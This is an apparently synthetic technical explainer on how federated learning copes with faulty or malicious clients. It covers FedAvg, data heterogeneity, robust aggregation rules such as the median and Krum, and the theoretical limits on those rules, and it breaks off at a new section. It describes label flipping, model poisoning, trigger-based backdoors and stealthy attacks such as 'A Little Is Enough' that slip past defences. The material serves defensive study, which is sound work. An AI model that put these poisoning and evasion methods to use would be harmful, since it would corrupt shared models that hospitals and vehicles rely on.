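# Robustness of Federated Learning to Hardware Failures and Data Poisoning in Hospitals, Robots and Vehicles

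## How federated learning works and how a participant can fail

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data from many owners without any of them handing over their data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records. It then sends a central server its update, the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what the model predicts from a given input). The server combines the updates, uses them to change the shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. Li, Talwalkar and colleagues, in *Federated Learning* (2019), also describe hospitals and fleets of autonomous vehicles as natural users, because law and medical ethics often require patient records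 to stay where they are, and fleets have private data and limited connections.

Federated learning also allows a fault at one participant to affect the others. For example, a miscalibrated scanner at one hospital misleads that hospital and also changes, perhaps only slightly, the model that every other hospital in the federation uses. The size of the change depends on the calculations in each training round.

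### One round of training

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round of training into five steps. The server selects some of the eligible clients; a phone, for instance, may have to be idle, charging and on wi-fi. The server then sends the selected clients the current parameters and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data. The server collects and combines the results. It then applies the combined result to the shared model, and the next round starts from the updated model. A typical phone application needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

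The client's part is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The client takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the model is on them, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $w$ is the list of all parameters, $b$ the batch, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. A client with $n_k$ examples, a batch size of $B$ and $E$ passes through its data takes about $E n_k / B$ of these steps before it reports to the server. The server does not monitor these steps, and a fault can enter at any point during them.

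The server then needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many results into one. The standard rule is the one McMahan and colleagues proposed, Federated Averaging or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

In this formula, $t$ is the round number and $S_t$ is the set of clients whose results the server uses in that round. Client $k$ trains from the shared model $w_t$ and reaches the parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. It holds $n_k$ examples, and $n$ is the total across all clients in $S_t$. The new shared model is therefore the mean of the clients' models, weighted by the number of examples each holds. Because the weights add up to one, the rule can also be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ is client $k$'s update.

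Nothing in the formula limits the size of a single term. Suppose that ten hospitals hold equal amounts of data, and that nine of them send updates that raise some parameter by 0.01. If the tenth sends −0.09, the mean is zero and the parameter stays where it was. If the tenth sends −9, the parameter falls by about 0.89, and the other nine might as well have stayed at home. (Robust aggregation rules, such as the median, exist to limit the influence of values like that.)

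The mean also relies on clients starting from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of two separately trained neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad model. FedAvg addresses this by starting every client in a round from the same $w_t$. A client that starts from different parameters, for example because its software failed to load the shared model, can therefore damage the averaged model.

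### Ten hospitals and a fleet of cars

Researchers distinguish two kinds of federation. In a cross-silo federation the clients are organisations, usually no more than a hundred of them, according to Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. Every client has a name, is almost always available and can join each round. In a cross-device federation the clients are phones, sensors or, according to *Scalable federated machine learning with FEDn* (2021), vehicles. Avent and colleagues give populations of a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round, and they expect 5% or more of those to fail or drop out before the round ends. The server has only a limited ability to control how devices are sampled, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021).

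When participants fail, cross-silo and cross-device federations differ mostly in how much weight each participant has and how often it takes part. Each of ten hospitals with equal data supplies a tenth of every round's update, so a persistent fault at one of them affects every round. In a fleet of 5,000 cars with equal data, where the server samples 100 per round, each car takes part in about one round in fifty and supplies a hundredth of that round's update. This is why Avent and colleagues think that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in a cross-device federation but do enormous damage in a cross-silo one.

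That comparison assumes one bad client, but cars of the same make share parts and software. If a faulty batch of cameras went into 5% of the fleet, an average round would include five affected cars, and fewer than one round in a hundred would include none. A fleet of thousands also differs from the phone systems for which researchers devised the category. Among hundreds of millions of phones, each will probably take part at most once, while a car in the fleet above would take part about twenty times in a thousand rounds, giving a persistent fault or an intruder repeated chances to affect the model. A group of two dozen warehouse robots would be about as large as the group of hospitals, but the robots would rely on batteries and wireless links.

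### Healthy clients that disagree

Clients' updates differ even when nothing is faulty, because their data differ. This is called heterogeneity, and the data are described as "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that each client's records cannot be treated as a random draw from a common pool.

Imagine nine general hospitals and one cancer centre that together train a model to find tumours on chest scans. All ten hold the same number of scans. At the general hospitals 2 scans in 100 show a tumour, at the cancer centre 60 in 100. What the federation wants is a model with a low average loss over everybody's scans,

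$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w),$$

where $K$ is the number of clients, $n$ now counts the examples of all of them, and $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on client $k$'s own data. But during local training the cancer centre lowers only its own $F_k$, and the model that does best there is one that readily takes a shadow for a tumour. The more steps the centre takes before reporting, the further it travels towards that model. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, describe this as drift: every client heads for its own optimum, and the mean of the places they reach can lie far from the optimum for all the data together. No one has made a mistake.

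Such drift has other sources besides case mix, and *Federated Learning* (2021), a review of medical applications, gives two examples. Hospitals buy different brands of scanner, so the same organ looks different from site to site, and one hospital may see five times as many patients as another. FedAvg is known to do worse on such data. It is still the baseline in biomedical work, according to the review *Safeguarding biomedical AI*.

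An unusual update is therefore weak evidence of a fault. *Don't Reach for the Stars* (2025) proposes a way to distinguish, in principle, a malfunctioning client from one that is merely different. A merely different client's model suits some distribution of data in the federation, whereas a malfunctioning client's model generally suits none. This test works for a client that sends random numbers. It works less well when a hospital's software has swapped the codes for two diseases, because the resulting model suits that hospital's incorrect records. Rejecting a sound update also does harm. A server that discarded the cancer centre's update as an outlier would lose what was learned from more than three quarters of the tumours in the federation.

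### What reaches the server when a client fails

The server has little to go on except what arrives, so it makes sense to order the failures that way.

In the simplest failure, the server receives nothing from a client because the client's computer has crashed, its battery has run down, or the link has failed. FedAvg can continue unchanged, since the server averages whatever it has received and $n$ shrinks accordingly. The danger is losing clients whose data differ from the rest. Li, Talwalkar and colleagues give the example of devices in remote areas, which drop out more often because their connections are poor. If the server ignores dropouts, it trains the model on too little of their data. If the cancer centre crashes, the remaining nine hospitals go on training with hardly any tumours, and none of the messages the server receives looks faulty.

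A client can also be a straggler, meaning that its update arrives late. If the server waits for it, all the other clients have to wait too, and in federations of devices the delay can run to hours or days. If the server closes the round without the straggler, the effect is the same as a dropout, with a bias towards clients that have fast hardware or little data to process. The server can instead use the update whenever it arrives, but the shared model will have changed by then. The update may be stale, meaning that it was computed from an older $w_t$ and may no longer point in a useful direction.

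Some updates arrive but are unusable. Computers store most parameters as floating-point numbers, a format with two special values, infinity and NaN ("not a number"). NaN is the result of an operation such as zero divided by zero, and any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. A single NaN from one client therefore makes that parameter NaN in the shared model, and all the clients start the next round from the damaged model.

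A programming error or a transient fault can produce these values. A transient fault is a brief hardware error after which the device works as before. The usual example is a flipped bit, where a 0 in memory becomes a 1 or the reverse, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 1.0 into infinity, 1.5 into NaN, and 0.5 into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, too little to notice.

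A server can check updates for NaN and infinity before averaging them. *AuditFL* (2026), a system for federations with open membership, distinguishes updates that fail such validity checks from updates that never arrived. Once the server rejects an invalid update, however, the effect is the same, because the round has one fewer client either way. A value such as $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ is finite and passes both checks, so only a limit on size will stop it.

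### Faulty data in a hospital and on a robot

An update of ordinary size that comes from wrong data is much harder to catch. The client's hardware computes correctly, training finishes, and the local loss falls, but the client has learned something false.

In a hospital, either the image or the label in a training example can be wrong. A CT scanner with a badly calibrated detector leaves faint rings on its images. If that scanner is in a ward where most patients are seriously ill, the model may learn to treat rings as a sign of illness. A fault in the record system can attach the wrong diagnosis to an undamaged image. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) attributes wrong labels to human error, defects in storage and communication, and deliberate mislabelling. It also distinguishes random errors from those that depend on the true class. Clerks'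 random mistakes push the model in many directions and partly cancel out, but a software migration that swaps the codes for benign and malignant nodules pushes it the same way in every batch, so it learns to mistake each for the other.

Suppose a robot's model learns from experience to predict imminent collisions using a range sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the simplest sensor fault, the reading sticks at two metres. The robot then records the same distance whether it collides or drives safely, so its update pushes the shared model to rely less on range. Drift is more insidious. If the sensor has slowly come to read 30 centimetres too short, an obstacle 40 centimetres away appears at 10. The robot passes it unharmed, and the model learns that a reading of 10 centimetres is safe. On a robot with a working sensor, the same rule leads to a crash. The robot with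 the faulty sensor may perform rather well, since its model has adapted to the error.

### An intruder in a car

An intruder who has compromised a car can make it send a wrong update deliberately. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish two methods in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. In data poisoning, the intruder alters the training data and then lets the car train as normal. This is typically done by label flipping, for example by changing the label of every stop sign in the car's memory to "speed limit". In model poisoning, the intruder manipulates the learning process or the update itself, for example by adding random noise to the update or multiplying it by a negative number so that it undoes what the other cars have learned. The small weight of one car does not protect the model by itself. If the car counts for one hundredth of the round, the intruder can move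 a parameter by a chosen amount by sending a hundred times that amount.

An update a hundred times too large is easy to notice. But each selected client receives the whole current model, so an intruder controlling one can work out roughly what a normal update would look like. Avent and colleagues warn that attackers with this knowledge may make their updates about the same size and spread as honest ones.

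Attackers also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse in general. In a targeted attack, the attacker changes the model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a car might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow sticker, which it mistakes for speed-limit signs. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the data or the update.

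Theorists often set these distinctions aside and assume a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing for one that may send anything, for any reason. A guarantee that holds against Byzantine clients therefore covers flipped bits, drifting sensors and clever intruders. Avent and colleagues suggest that this standard may be stricter than necessary for a client that can corrupt only its data.

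### Why the server cannot look at the data

Federated learning keeps training data off the server by design, so an engineer there cannot inspect the data when a model behaves oddly, as they could with pooled data. Avent and colleagues mention a preprocessing bug that inverts the pixels of a client's images, which anyone looking at the images would notice but the server cannot detect directly. Hospitals face the same problem. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, note that access rules may bar team members from seeing the component datasets just when real data, with real biases, replace the test data. Many systems restrict the server further with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

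*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Google system that moves training from phones to a server. Phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and protected hardware on the server decrypts the data only for programs that Google has published in advance. A phone therefore cannot spoil training with a miscalculated update, but it can still upload examples with wrong labels, and the operator still cannot read the examples.

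The server receives only the update, which does not show what caused it. The update depends on the shared model, the client's data, the training program and the random order of the batches. A technician who swaps two diagnosis codes by mistake and an intruder who swaps them on purpose leave identical records, which give the same update. No test of the update alone can tell the two apart. Ellrott and colleagues warn that a site with an unintended bias can affect the shared model much as a poisoner would. They suggest watching for changes in overall performance and matching them with the sites that contributed.

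That kind of matching requires the server to identify the sender of each update. With ten hospitals it usually can, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates, and someone can then ask the radiology department whether the scanner is due for service. In the typical cross-device design, the server keeps no client identifiers, so it cannot even determine whether two unusual updates came from the same car.

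## What theory says about faulty updates: slower, shifted or failed convergence

The effect of a faulty update on the shared model depends on the values in the update, regardless of which fault produced them. The main effects appear even in a federation small enough to work out by hand.

### Ten clients and one parameter

Imagine a model with a single parameter $w$ and ten clients that each have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, so that all ten agree on 1 as the best value. The gradient of this loss is $w-1$. In every round each client sends its gradient at the current $w$. The server takes a plain mean and moves $w$ by half of that mean in the opposite direction:

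$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} g_k$$

Most of the proofs below assume that each client sends one gradient per round, as in this example. Here, the update as defined earlier is −0.5 times the gradient. FedAvg lets clients take many steps before they report, which adds drift that most of these proofs leave out.

Training starts at $w=0$. In the first round, every client sends −1 and $w$ moves to 0.5. The next two rounds move it to 0.75 and then 0.875. The distance to the right answer halves each round, so less than 1% of it is left after 7 rounds. The table shows the result when some of the ten clients fail.

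| Faulty clients | Mean gradient at the server | What happens to $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $w-1$ | Within 1% of the answer in 7 rounds |
| One sends zeros | $0.9(w-1)$ | Within 1% in 8 rounds |
| One sends reversed gradients | $0.8(w-1)$ | Within 1% in 10 rounds |
| Four send reversed gradients | $0.2(w-1)$ | Within 1% in 44 rounds |
| Five send reversed gradients | $0$ | Stalls at 0 |
| Six send reversed gradients | $-0.2(w-1)$ | Diverges |
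| One has poisoned data with its optimum at −1 | $w-0.8$ | Settles at 0.8, at full speed |
| One adds noise with standard deviation 10 | $w-1$ plus noise with standard deviation 1 | Jitters around 1 by about 0.58 |
| One always sends 9 | $0.9w$ | Stays at 0 for ever |
| One sends NaN | NaN | Becomes NaN after one round |

The client that sends zeros could be one that has crashed. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the server replaces a missing gradient with a zero vector, which adds one round in this example. FedAvg averages only the updates that arrive, so here the crash would add no rounds.

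A reversed gradient does more harm than a missing one because it also cancels a healthy one. With four reversed clients, only two tenths of the mean gradient remains. The server could compensate by raising the step size to 2.5, which would bring the federation back to 7 rounds, but it would have to know about the fault. If the four clients recovered and the step size stayed at 2.5, $w$ would overshoot, and its distance from the answer would grow by half in every round.

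The client with poisoned data does not slow training. It correctly computes the gradient of its loss, $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$, and the mean of the ten losses has its minimum at 0.8. Training converges to 0.8 as fast as it would to 1, and the loss curve looks normal, but extra rounds don't bring the model any nearer to 1.

Noise is easier to tolerate. Averaging divides the noisy client's error by ten, and half of the result enters $w$. Old errors halve each round as new ones arrive, so the standard deviation of $w$ settles at $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58. A step size of 0.1 would reduce it to about 0.23, but a federation with no faulty clients would then need 44 rounds to converge instead of 7.

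At $w=0$, each of the other nine clients sends −1, so the client stuck at 9 cancels them exactly. A client stuck at another value $c$ would take the model to $1-c/9$, so the error grows in proportion to $c$, without limit.

### One client can defeat any weighted mean

Blanchard and colleagues proved that this weakness has nothing to do with the choice of weights. Let the server combine the clients' vectors by any linear rule,

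$$F(V_1,\ldots,V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i,$$

with fixed weights $\lambda_i$, none of them zero. Let $U$ be whatever result the last client wants. That client sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i .$$

Multiplying this vector by its weight $\lambda_n$ gives $U$ minus the other clients' total contribution. When the server adds that contribution, it cancels and leaves $F=U$, which completes the proof. For example, if ten clients have equal weights and nine send −1, the tenth must send 9 to make the mean 0, as the stuck client in the table does.

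FedAvg is a linear rule with weights $n_k/n$, so the result applies to it. Setting a faulty client's weight to zero would exclude its update, but the server would have to know which client is faulty.

The formula also requires the faulty client to know what all the others are sending. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients know this and can collude. A client with a broken sensor can do neither, so it will hardly ever move the model to a particular set of parameters, but one sufficiently large error can still ruin the model. The essential assumption in the proof is that a client can send a vector of any length. If the server shortens overlong updates, its aggregation rule is no longer linear and the result doesn't apply.

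### Median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum

Suppose five clients report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 100 for the same parameter. The mean is 20.8, which is far from every reported value. Researchers have proposed many rules for combining such values that give a result near 1, and four of them appear in almost every study.

The coordinate-wise median is the simplest. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' reported values and takes the middle one. Here the sorted list is 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 100, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the client that reported 100 had reported a million.

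For the trimmed mean, the server also sorts the reports, then drops as many from each end as it expects faulty clients and averages the rest. With one dropped from each end, the result is (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3, or about 1.03. This keeps more of the healthy clients' information than the median does, but the server has to guess how many clients are faulty. If two clients had reported 100 and the server had dropped only one report from each end, the other 100 would have stayed in the average.

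The geometric median treats each client's whole update as a point in space, and looks for the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - x_i \rVert$$

The ordinary mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a report 100 units away counts ten thousand times as much as a report 1 unit away. The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances themselves, so every report pulls the result towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In the example, the distances add up to 99.2 at the median of 1.0 and to 158.4 at the mean of 20.8. With more parameters, no formula exists for the geometric median, and the server approximates it in repeated steps.

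Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns the update of a single client, the one with the closest neighbours. If up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may be faulty, the server scores each update by adding up its $n-f-2$ smallest squared distances to the others, then picks the update with the lowest score. Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, and $f=1$, so each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The updates of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, both updates of 1.0 score 0.01, and 100 scores about 19,582, so Krum returns 1.0.

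Krum leaves out the distant neighbours because otherwise two faulty clients could help each other. For example, five healthy clients might report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, while one faulty client reports 100 and another 17.5. The mean of all seven reports is then 17.5. The mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the reports, so a rule that counted all the distances would choose 17.5. Krum counts only the distances to each report's three nearest neighbours, so it does not choose 17.5, which has no other reports nearby.

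The proof for Krum requires $2f+2<n$, so at most three of ten hospitals can be faulty. It also requires the noise in the healthy gradients to be small compared with the gradient itself. This becomes hard to satisfy late in training, when the gradient approaches zero, and is even harder in models with many parameters. The server also has to compare every pair of updates, which takes little computation for ten hospitals but a lot for thousands of cars.

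Krum, which chooses one client's whole update, can fail when hardware faults affect every client. If memory errors corrupt one parameter in every robot's update, a different parameter in each, Krum has no clean update to choose. The coordinate-wise median is barely affected, because at most one value is wrong for each parameter. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns one of its inputs can withstand faults scattered across parameters in this way.

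### Why the faulty clients must be a minority

If the server in the ten-client example rejects NaN and then takes the median, faults in up to four clients have no effect, and training again takes 7 rounds. This works so well because all the healthy clients send the same number, which doesn't happen in a real federation. With five reversed clients, the two middle reports are $w-1$ and $1-w$, their mean is zero, and training stalls as before. With six, the median equals the reversed clients' report, and the distance to the answer grows by half in each round. Under the plain mean it grew by only a tenth, so the median does worse than the mean once the faulty clients are in the majority.

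The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the fraction of faulty clients at which the rule can no longer guarantee a bounded error. It cannot exceed one half for any rule. If five clients report one value and five report another, either group could be the healthy one, and the two values can be arbitrarily far apart.

Below one half the error is bounded but seldom zero. Theorists measure it with a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. Let $S$ be any set of $n-f$ clients that might be the healthy ones and $\bar{x}_S$ the mean of their updates. A rule $F$ has the coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every such set,

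$$\lVert F(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 .$$

In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the healthy updates. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, as an example with ten clients shows. Suppose eight clients report 0, two report 1, and $f=2$. If the two that reported 1 are faulty, the healthy reports have zero variance, so the rule must return exactly 0. If those two are healthy and two of the clients that reported 0 are faulty, the rule receives the same reports and still returns 0, but the right answer is 2/8, or 0.25. The squared error is then 0.0625, which is a third of the healthy reports' variance of 0.1875, and $f/(n-2f)$ is also a third.

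The limit for ten clients is 0.125 with one faulty client, 0.33 with two, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. Until recently, it was unclear how close the popular rules come to this limit. MultiKrum, a variant that averages the $m$ updates with the best Krum scores, had no guarantee, although practitioners generally prefer it to Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. For ten clients of which two may be faulty, their formulas give a coefficient between 1.0 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum with $m=8$. MultiKrum has the better guarantee because its upper bound is lower, but the ranges overlap, so the proof doesn't settle which rule is better in the worst case. Both ranges are well above the limit of 0.33.

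### When healthy clients disagree

All these guarantees depend on the variance of the healthy updates, which can be large in a federation of hospitals. The rules can then fail even when no client is faulty. If six clients report −1 and five report +1, the mean is about −0.09, but the median and Krum both return −1. Skewed data have a similar effect. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26, and adding clients doesn't remove the difference.

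Karimireddy, He and Jaggi tested this on images of handwritten digits in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). In the first test, 20 healthy clients held different digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, all digits were equally common, and five of the 25 clients were faulty and copied the update of one healthy client. The table gives the percentage of test images that the model classified correctly.

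| Aggregation rule | No faulty clients | No faulty clients, with bucketing | Five copying clients | Five copying clients, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Without faulty clients, Krum and the two medians learned the most common digits and ignored the rest. They would likewise ignore the cancer centre's updates among those of nine general hospitals. The copying clients make one healthy client seem more typical than it is, and no filter can detect them by content because every update they send is a good one. A registration error that enrolled one hospital's server six times would have the same effect.

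Bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, is easy to add. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups (pairs, in this test) and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than single updates do. However, one faulty member spoils a whole pair, so in the worst case the faulty share doubles. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that bucketing also cannot guarantee less disagreement in every round, because it relies on a random shuffle. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it and then applies the robust rule.

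Centred clipping did not need such help. The server compares each report with the previous round's result, shortens any difference longer than a set radius to that radius, and adds the average difference to the previous result. In the example with five reports, the result is 1.1 if the server starts from 1.0 and uses a radius of 0.5. The proven guarantee is much weaker than the test results. It covers at most 10% faulty clients, and at 10% it allows a squared error 400 times the squared distance between two typical healthy updates. The right radius also depends on how much the healthy clients differ, which the server doesn't know.

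Better rules can reduce the damage from heterogeneity but cannot eliminate it, because the server cannot reliably tell an unusual hospital from a faulty one. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error that remains. If a fraction $\delta$ of the clients is faulty and the healthy clients' gradients lie at an average squared distance of $\zeta^2$ from their mean, then for any training method there is a federation in which the squared gradient at the final model is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$, however long training runs, whereas it would be zero at the true optimum.

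Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found the exact form of the limit. They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. With $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the loss of client $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ for the mean loss of the healthy clients $\mathcal{H}$, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

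for every setting $\theta$ of the parameters. $G$ covers the disagreement that persists at the common optimum, where the mean gradient is zero. $B$ covers disagreement that grows as the model moves away from it. Earlier theory had used $G$ alone, which fails even for fitting a straight line. Take two clients with one data point each, such that one has the gradient $\theta$ and the other always has the gradient 0. Their variance is $\theta^2/4$, which no fixed $G^2$ can bound, but $B=1$ and $G=0$ describe the pair exactly.

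Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the healthy clients' mean loss at the final model may exceed its minimum. Allouah and colleagues proved that a training method can guarantee $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\big(n-(2+B^2)f\big)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is a lower limit on how sharply the healthy clients' mean loss curves upwards.

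The first condition lowers the breakdown point from the usual one half at $B=0$ to one third at $B=1$ and one sixth at $B=2$. Ten hospitals with $B=2$ can tolerate one faulty member but not two, and once $B^2$ reaches 8 they cannot tolerate any. The second condition is the error floor, which triples for ten clients, two of them faulty, when $B^2$ rises from 0 to 2.

The proof shows how a minority of faulty clients can lead the server to a wrong model. It divides the $n$ clients into three groups. The first group has $f$ clients with their optimum at some point $z$, and the second has $f$ clients with their optimum at 0. The remaining $n-2f$ clients also have their optimum at 0, but their loss is so flat that it barely changes from one model to another. The server receives the same updates whether the first or the second group is faulty, so any model it chooses is wrong in at least one of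 the two cases. The larger $B$ is, the flatter the third group's loss may be and the further $z$ may lie from 0. At the breakdown point this distance becomes unlimited. Because the third group has so little influence, the server is in effect choosing between $f$ faulty clients and $f$ healthy ones. Much the same could happen if only two of ten hospitals saw a certain rare disease and one of them mislabelled it, since the other eight could contribute little on how to label it.

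This kind of lower bound describes the worst federation that meets its assumptions, and a particular federation may do much better. Still, Allouah and colleagues found the effect in practice. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten healthy clients, each holding examples of a single digit, and added between one and nine clients that reversed their gradients. Even with nearest-neighbour mixing, all four rules they tried (Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians) failed once there were four or more faulty clients, which is more than a quarter of the total.

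They also found that faulty clients can slow training down. For a robust rule with coefficient $\kappa$, their guarantee on the remaining error after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)} + e^{-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-\kappa B^2)T}\,\big(\text{initial error}\big),$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the loss may curve. The left-hand term is the floor. The right-hand term shrinks with every round, but more slowly by the factor $1-\kappa B^2$. With the best conceivable coefficient for two faulty clients in ten, $\kappa=1/3$, and with $B^2=2$, that factor is a third, so the guarantee takes three times as many rounds. Allouah and colleagues saw a slowdown in their experiments too, but left open whether every method must suffer it.

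If $G$ is zero, all healthy clients have zero gradient at the same model, and the floor vanishes. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training then reaches the exact optimum as long as $B$ and the faulty share are small enough. As training proceeds, the healthy updates grow more alike, so faulty ones stand out more. The researchers argue that modern neural networks usually meet this condition on $G$ because they have enough parameters to fit every client's data perfectly. That seems optimistic for hospitals. If radiologists at two hospitals label the same kind of image differently, and nothing in the image reveals where it comes from, no model can fit both sets of labels, however many parameters it has.

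### Small errors that repeat, and the use of momentum

So far we have treated the clients' own gradients as exact. In practice they vary from one batch of examples to the next, with some standard deviation $\sigma$, which makes faulty gradients harder to detect. In the attack "A Little Is Enough", the faulty clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the healthy gradients and send the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. In any one round, this report is less extreme than many healthy ones. But its error points in the same direction every round and therefore accumulates, while the healthy errors vary in direction and average out.

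A drifting range sensor can produce the same pattern without anyone planning it, because it pushes the robot's gradient slightly in the same direction every round.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that faulty updates can keep the final loss above the optimum by an amount of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, no matter how long training runs, if the server combines each round's reports without using earlier rounds or tracking who sent them. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all work this way.

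Their remedy is momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $g_t$, each client sends a running average,

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t ,$$

which covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds. Averaging shrinks the random errors of healthy clients but leaves a constant error as it is. Take a faulty client that is off by half a standard deviation in every round. Without momentum nobody would notice. With $\beta=0.9$ the healthy reports vary so much less that the same error amounts to about 2.2 of their standard deviations, and with $\beta=0.99$ to about 7. A robust rule can then limit it. In tests on small colour photographs with 25 clients, of which 5 were faulty (11 for one of the attacks), momentum generally improved every rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tried.

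The proof requires the same clients to be faulty throughout. If the faults move from one client to another between rounds, the lower bound also applies to methods with a memory. The assumption is reasonable for a drifting sensor or a badly calibrated scanner. Bit flips that affect a different robot each round violate it, although such random errors are rarely coordinated as the worst case requires. Large fleets pose another difficulty, because a car that takes part in one round out of fifty has a running average of gradients from very old models.

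Momentum also does nothing about heterogeneity. A hospital with unusual patients differs from the others in the same direction every round, just as a drifting sensor does, and averaging over time makes both stand out. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, made this precise. Without momentum, they showed, noise and heterogeneity both add to the error floor, which is of the order of

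$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2} .$$

Momentum removes the $\sigma^2$ term, which comes from the noise, but leaves the $G^2$ term. Earlier work had suggested this, but its upper and lower bounds didn't match. Ruan and colleagues proved lower bounds that match their upper bounds up to constant factors, so a sharper analysis of the same method won't remove the $G^2$ term.

The optimiser doesn't seem to matter much either. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) studies Muon, a recent optimiser popular for training language models. Muon equalises the strength of each weight matrix's averaged gradient in all directions, which fixes the length of every step in advance. A faulty client can therefore change a step's direction but not its length. In simulations with image classifiers and a small language model, the version with Muon kept more of its accuracy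 under attack than ordinary gradient descent. The proven guarantee still contains an error floor from heterogeneity.

### What the server can do with more information

The limits above apply to a server that sees nothing but updates. Several recent methods give it something else to go on.

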